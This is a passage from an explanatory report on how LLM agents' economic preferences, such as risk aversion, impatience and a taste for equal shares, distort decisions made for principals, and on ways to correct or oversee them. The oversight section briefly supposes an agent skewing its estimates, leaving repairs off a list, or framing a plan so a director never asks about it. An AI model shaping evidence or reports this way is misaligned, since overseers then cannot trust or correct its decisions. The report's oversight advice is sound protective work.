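| Moral weight | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.50) |

In the self-interested version, the guilt estimate did not reach its target but fell below 0.5, the threshold below which an agent will not give up a dollar to provide someone else with a dollar. By these estimates, GPT-4o would share the trade-fair refund and the trained version would keep it. The training also carried over to a pricing game. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price, while GPT-4o charged more. Scores for social bias and resistance to misuse improved, and factual accuracy stayed about the same.

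The individual choices are less reassuring than these averages. The self-interested version always cooperated when it moved first, even in a game where, given its stated beliefs, cooperating was worth 27.5 points and betraying was worth 50.3. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because the training set contained many games where cooperating first was best. The model seems to have partly learned a habit of cooperating first instead of learning to calculate which choice would earn more points.

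The self-interested version made a stranger mistake in the ultimatum game. It refused every time when accepting an offer earned 15 points and refusing earned 10, whereas untrained GPT-4o accepted about half the time. A firm that checked only the fitted guilt parameter would not notice that the agent was losing its principal's money.

Other researchers have also trained models towards a chosen attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues used a formula with the desired preference to generate choices between lotteries, trained models on those choices, and found that this gave steadier results than prompting. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, trained a small open model towards preset levels of risk aversion and report that its choices closely matched those levels. But they made models answer with a single letter, so the result may not hold for an agent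 that reasons at length before it acts.

Switching models is sometimes a simpler fix than training. Lu and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini behaved almost exactly like self-interested players without any such training. But o4-mini strongly favored equal pay in the work-allocation test by Fish and colleagues, so switching models to remove a bias from one job may leave it in another.

### Fine-tuning on human judgements

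Han and colleagues trained two models on people's answers to the treasure questions, with much less success. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mainly by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3's accuracy fell by more than 40% on the questions about swapping shares. Han and colleagues attribute these results to the small amount of human data and don't reject fine-tuning in general.

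The two kinds of training data also differ in consistency, which probably matters. Lu and colleagues could use a formula to generate as many examples as they liked, each with one right answer, but people disagree. If 60% of people accept a certain share, a model that learns the most common answer accepts it every time, and the other 40% have no influence. A foundation that trains its agent on past decisions by ten grant officers could get the majority's habits, including their shared mistakes. It would do better to agree on a rule first and train the agent on that.

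### Letting a solver decide

If the principal can write the rule as a formula, the model may not need to learn it. The principal states the objective and the limits, and a solver (ordinary optimization software) computes the best allocation. The model only collects the facts and explains the result. In the planning test by Shi and colleagues, two simple rules outscored all 20 language models, which suggests that models aren't needed to compute the allocation.

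Suppose the association has $200,000 and four possible repairs. It tells the solver to discount at 5% and maximize the value of prevented damage minus the cost of the repairs.

| Repair | Cost | Damage prevented | Value today | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | $100,000 | $200,000 in 10 years | $122,783 | $22,783 |
| Boiler | $60,000 | $90,000 in 5 years | $70,517 | $10,517 |
| Drains | $80,000 | $130,000 in 8 years | $87,989 | $7,989 |
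| Windows | $40,000 | $50,000 in 3 years | $43,192 | $3,192 |

The solver picks the roof, the boiler and the windows, which use the whole budget and gain $36,492. Impatience can't affect this selection, because the model never chooses between now and later.

But the model still supplies the numbers. If it underestimates the roof damage by just 12%, putting it below about $175,900, the solver chooses to repair the drains instead of the roof, and the association loses about $14,800 in today's money. Dating the damage 13 years away instead of 10 has the same effect. The model could also leave a repair off the list, or describe the plan so that the director never asks about the roof. The bias would then be in the evidence rather than the decision, as it could be with the cautious income figures in a mortgage memo.

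Estimates are easier to check than preferences because they can eventually be compared with what happens. The association can ask for a range and a source for every figure and run the solver at both ends of the range. If the two runs produce different plans, a surveyor should check the figure. A second estimate from someone who hasn't seen the plan would also help.

The method depends on a complete objective. This objective ignores the tenants, so the solver would leave a family without heating if the boiler brought in too little money. The director would have to add a rule that every home needs a working boiler. Such rules are difficult to write, but they let people see the trade-off and argue about it. The method suits budgets and rosters better than negotiations, although the principal can still set a maximum price before a negotiation starts.

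### Spending caps and approval

A principal who can't fully correct an agent can limit what it may do alone. A cap on each payment prevents a single disastrous purchase, and a cap on the monthly total limits the damage from many small ones. But caps only restrain an agent that spends too much, so the principal needs a separate check on one that refuses good loans or necessary repairs. Allianz's agents in Australia, for example, refer a small claim to staff if it is likely to be rejected.

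Human approval is most useful where the agent's decision is likely to change. Buchanan and Foster found that models ranked investments fairly consistently, but that the strength of their preference changed when the options were reordered or when an option clearly worse than another was added. This instability affects the choice only when two options are close.

Suppose again that the association's agent discounts at 6% on average, give or take 1 percentage point depending on the wording. A $100,000 repair that prevents damage in ten years is worth making at a 4% rate if the damage would exceed about $148,000, and at an 8% rate if it would exceed about $216,000. The association can send repairs that prevent damage between these two amounts to a surveyor and leave the rest to the agent.

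If the surveyor has time for only some of them, the ones in the middle of the band matter most. A repair that prevents $165,000 of damage is worth doing at 5%, and the agent will probably refuse it, but the mistake costs only about $1,300, so the average loss is about $1,000. At $210,000, a refusal costs almost $29,000 but would happen less than 5% of the time, so the average loss is about $1,300. At $180,000, a mistake is both fairly likely and fairly expensive, and the average loss is about $5,000. Very large or irreversible decisions should go to a person even outside the band, because the estimate of the agent's rate could be wrong.

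### Do reviewers catch a steady lean?

Reviewers often miss a bias if they see the agent's answer first. In the University of Bayreuth's savings experiment, most participants chose the more expensive fund when a chatbot recommended it, although they could reject the advice.

Experts are less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but they still do so too often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were about 80% and 20%.

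Staff at an American child-welfare hotline did better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a period when a software fault showed staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had information besides the score.

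Neither the radiologists nor the hotline staff faced a steady economic bias, which should be harder to spot because each decision looks reasonable on its own. A surveyor who sees the agent refuse one roof can't tell whether the agent is impatient. As with benefit claims, reviewers should decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers. Someone should then check whether the disagreements tend to go in one direction.

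Suppose surveyors decide 100 cases this way and disagree with the agent on ten. If the agent was stricter in all ten, it probably has a bias, because random disagreements would all fall on the same side only one time in 512. The surveyors could share a bias of their own, so the association should also compare both sets of answers with its 5% rule.

### Logs, updates and a mix of models

This comparison is possible only if the agent logs its decisions, including refusals, which a list of completed payments would leave out. Each entry should record the option the agent chose, the options it passed over, its estimates, its instructions and the model version.

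*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that most models keep a similar attitude to risk across very different tasks, but attitudes differ between model families and generations. If so, a firm can rely on a test result a little longer while the model stays the same, but not after an update. The firm should keep the old version available until the new one passes the same tests.

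Using different models for linked decisions also reduces the chance that one error affects them all. An association might have one model estimate the damage and another check the estimate. But this helps only with errors the models don't share. All twelve models in Buchanan and Foster's study were risk-averse, though to different degrees, and nearly all those in the work-allocation test favored equal pay. A mix of these models would still be biased in the same direction. A fixed rule or a person with independent information adds more variety than another language model.

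### What the law requires

The table summarizes the main rules for four sensitive uses.

| Use | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | High-risk under the AI Act when the borrower is an individual | Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, or tell applicants they can ask for them | Lenders must check affordability and aim for good outcomes for retail customers |
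| Insurance | High-risk for pricing and risk assessment in life and health cover | Mostly state law; many states expect a written AI program and checks for unfair discrimination | Insurers must offer fair value and handle claims promptly and fairly |
| Benefits | High-risk when a public authority uses AI to decide eligibility | Notice and a hearing before welfare payments stop; federal agencies must test high-impact AI | Statute sets the entitlement, and claimants can appeal |
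| Triage | High-risk for emergency patients | Software may count as a medical device | Software may count as a medical device |

The EU's AI Act requires risk management, logs, adequate accuracy and human oversight for high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to override it, and must know that users tend to trust automated advice too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as some medical devices.

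Data protection law already applies. The EU restricts letting software alone make decisions that have serious effects. Its highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so having a person sign off may not be enough to avoid the restriction if that person always agrees with the software. Britain has no general AI law, but people there can contest a significant automated decision and ask for a person to review it.

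None of these rules mentions an AI system's risk aversion, patience or preference for equal shares. The closest is financial advisers' duty to match a client's risk tolerance, but it covers advice, not lending or purchasing.

The loss-averse lending agent refuses applicants who would be profitable on average. If it treats all applicants alike, gives "insufficient income" as its reason, keeps full logs and has a human supervisor, it could comply with every rule in the credit row while turning away hundreds of good borrowers. Discrimination law might apply if the refusals fell more heavily on a protected group, but it wouldn't make the lender correct the loss aversion.

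The law sets out what each claimant should get in public benefits, so an agent that gives someone less breaks the rule, whatever the cause. Most other uses have no such standard, so the principal has to set one, for instance by writing the required discount rate or repayment threshold into the contract with the agent's supplier, along with a test the agent must pass after each update.
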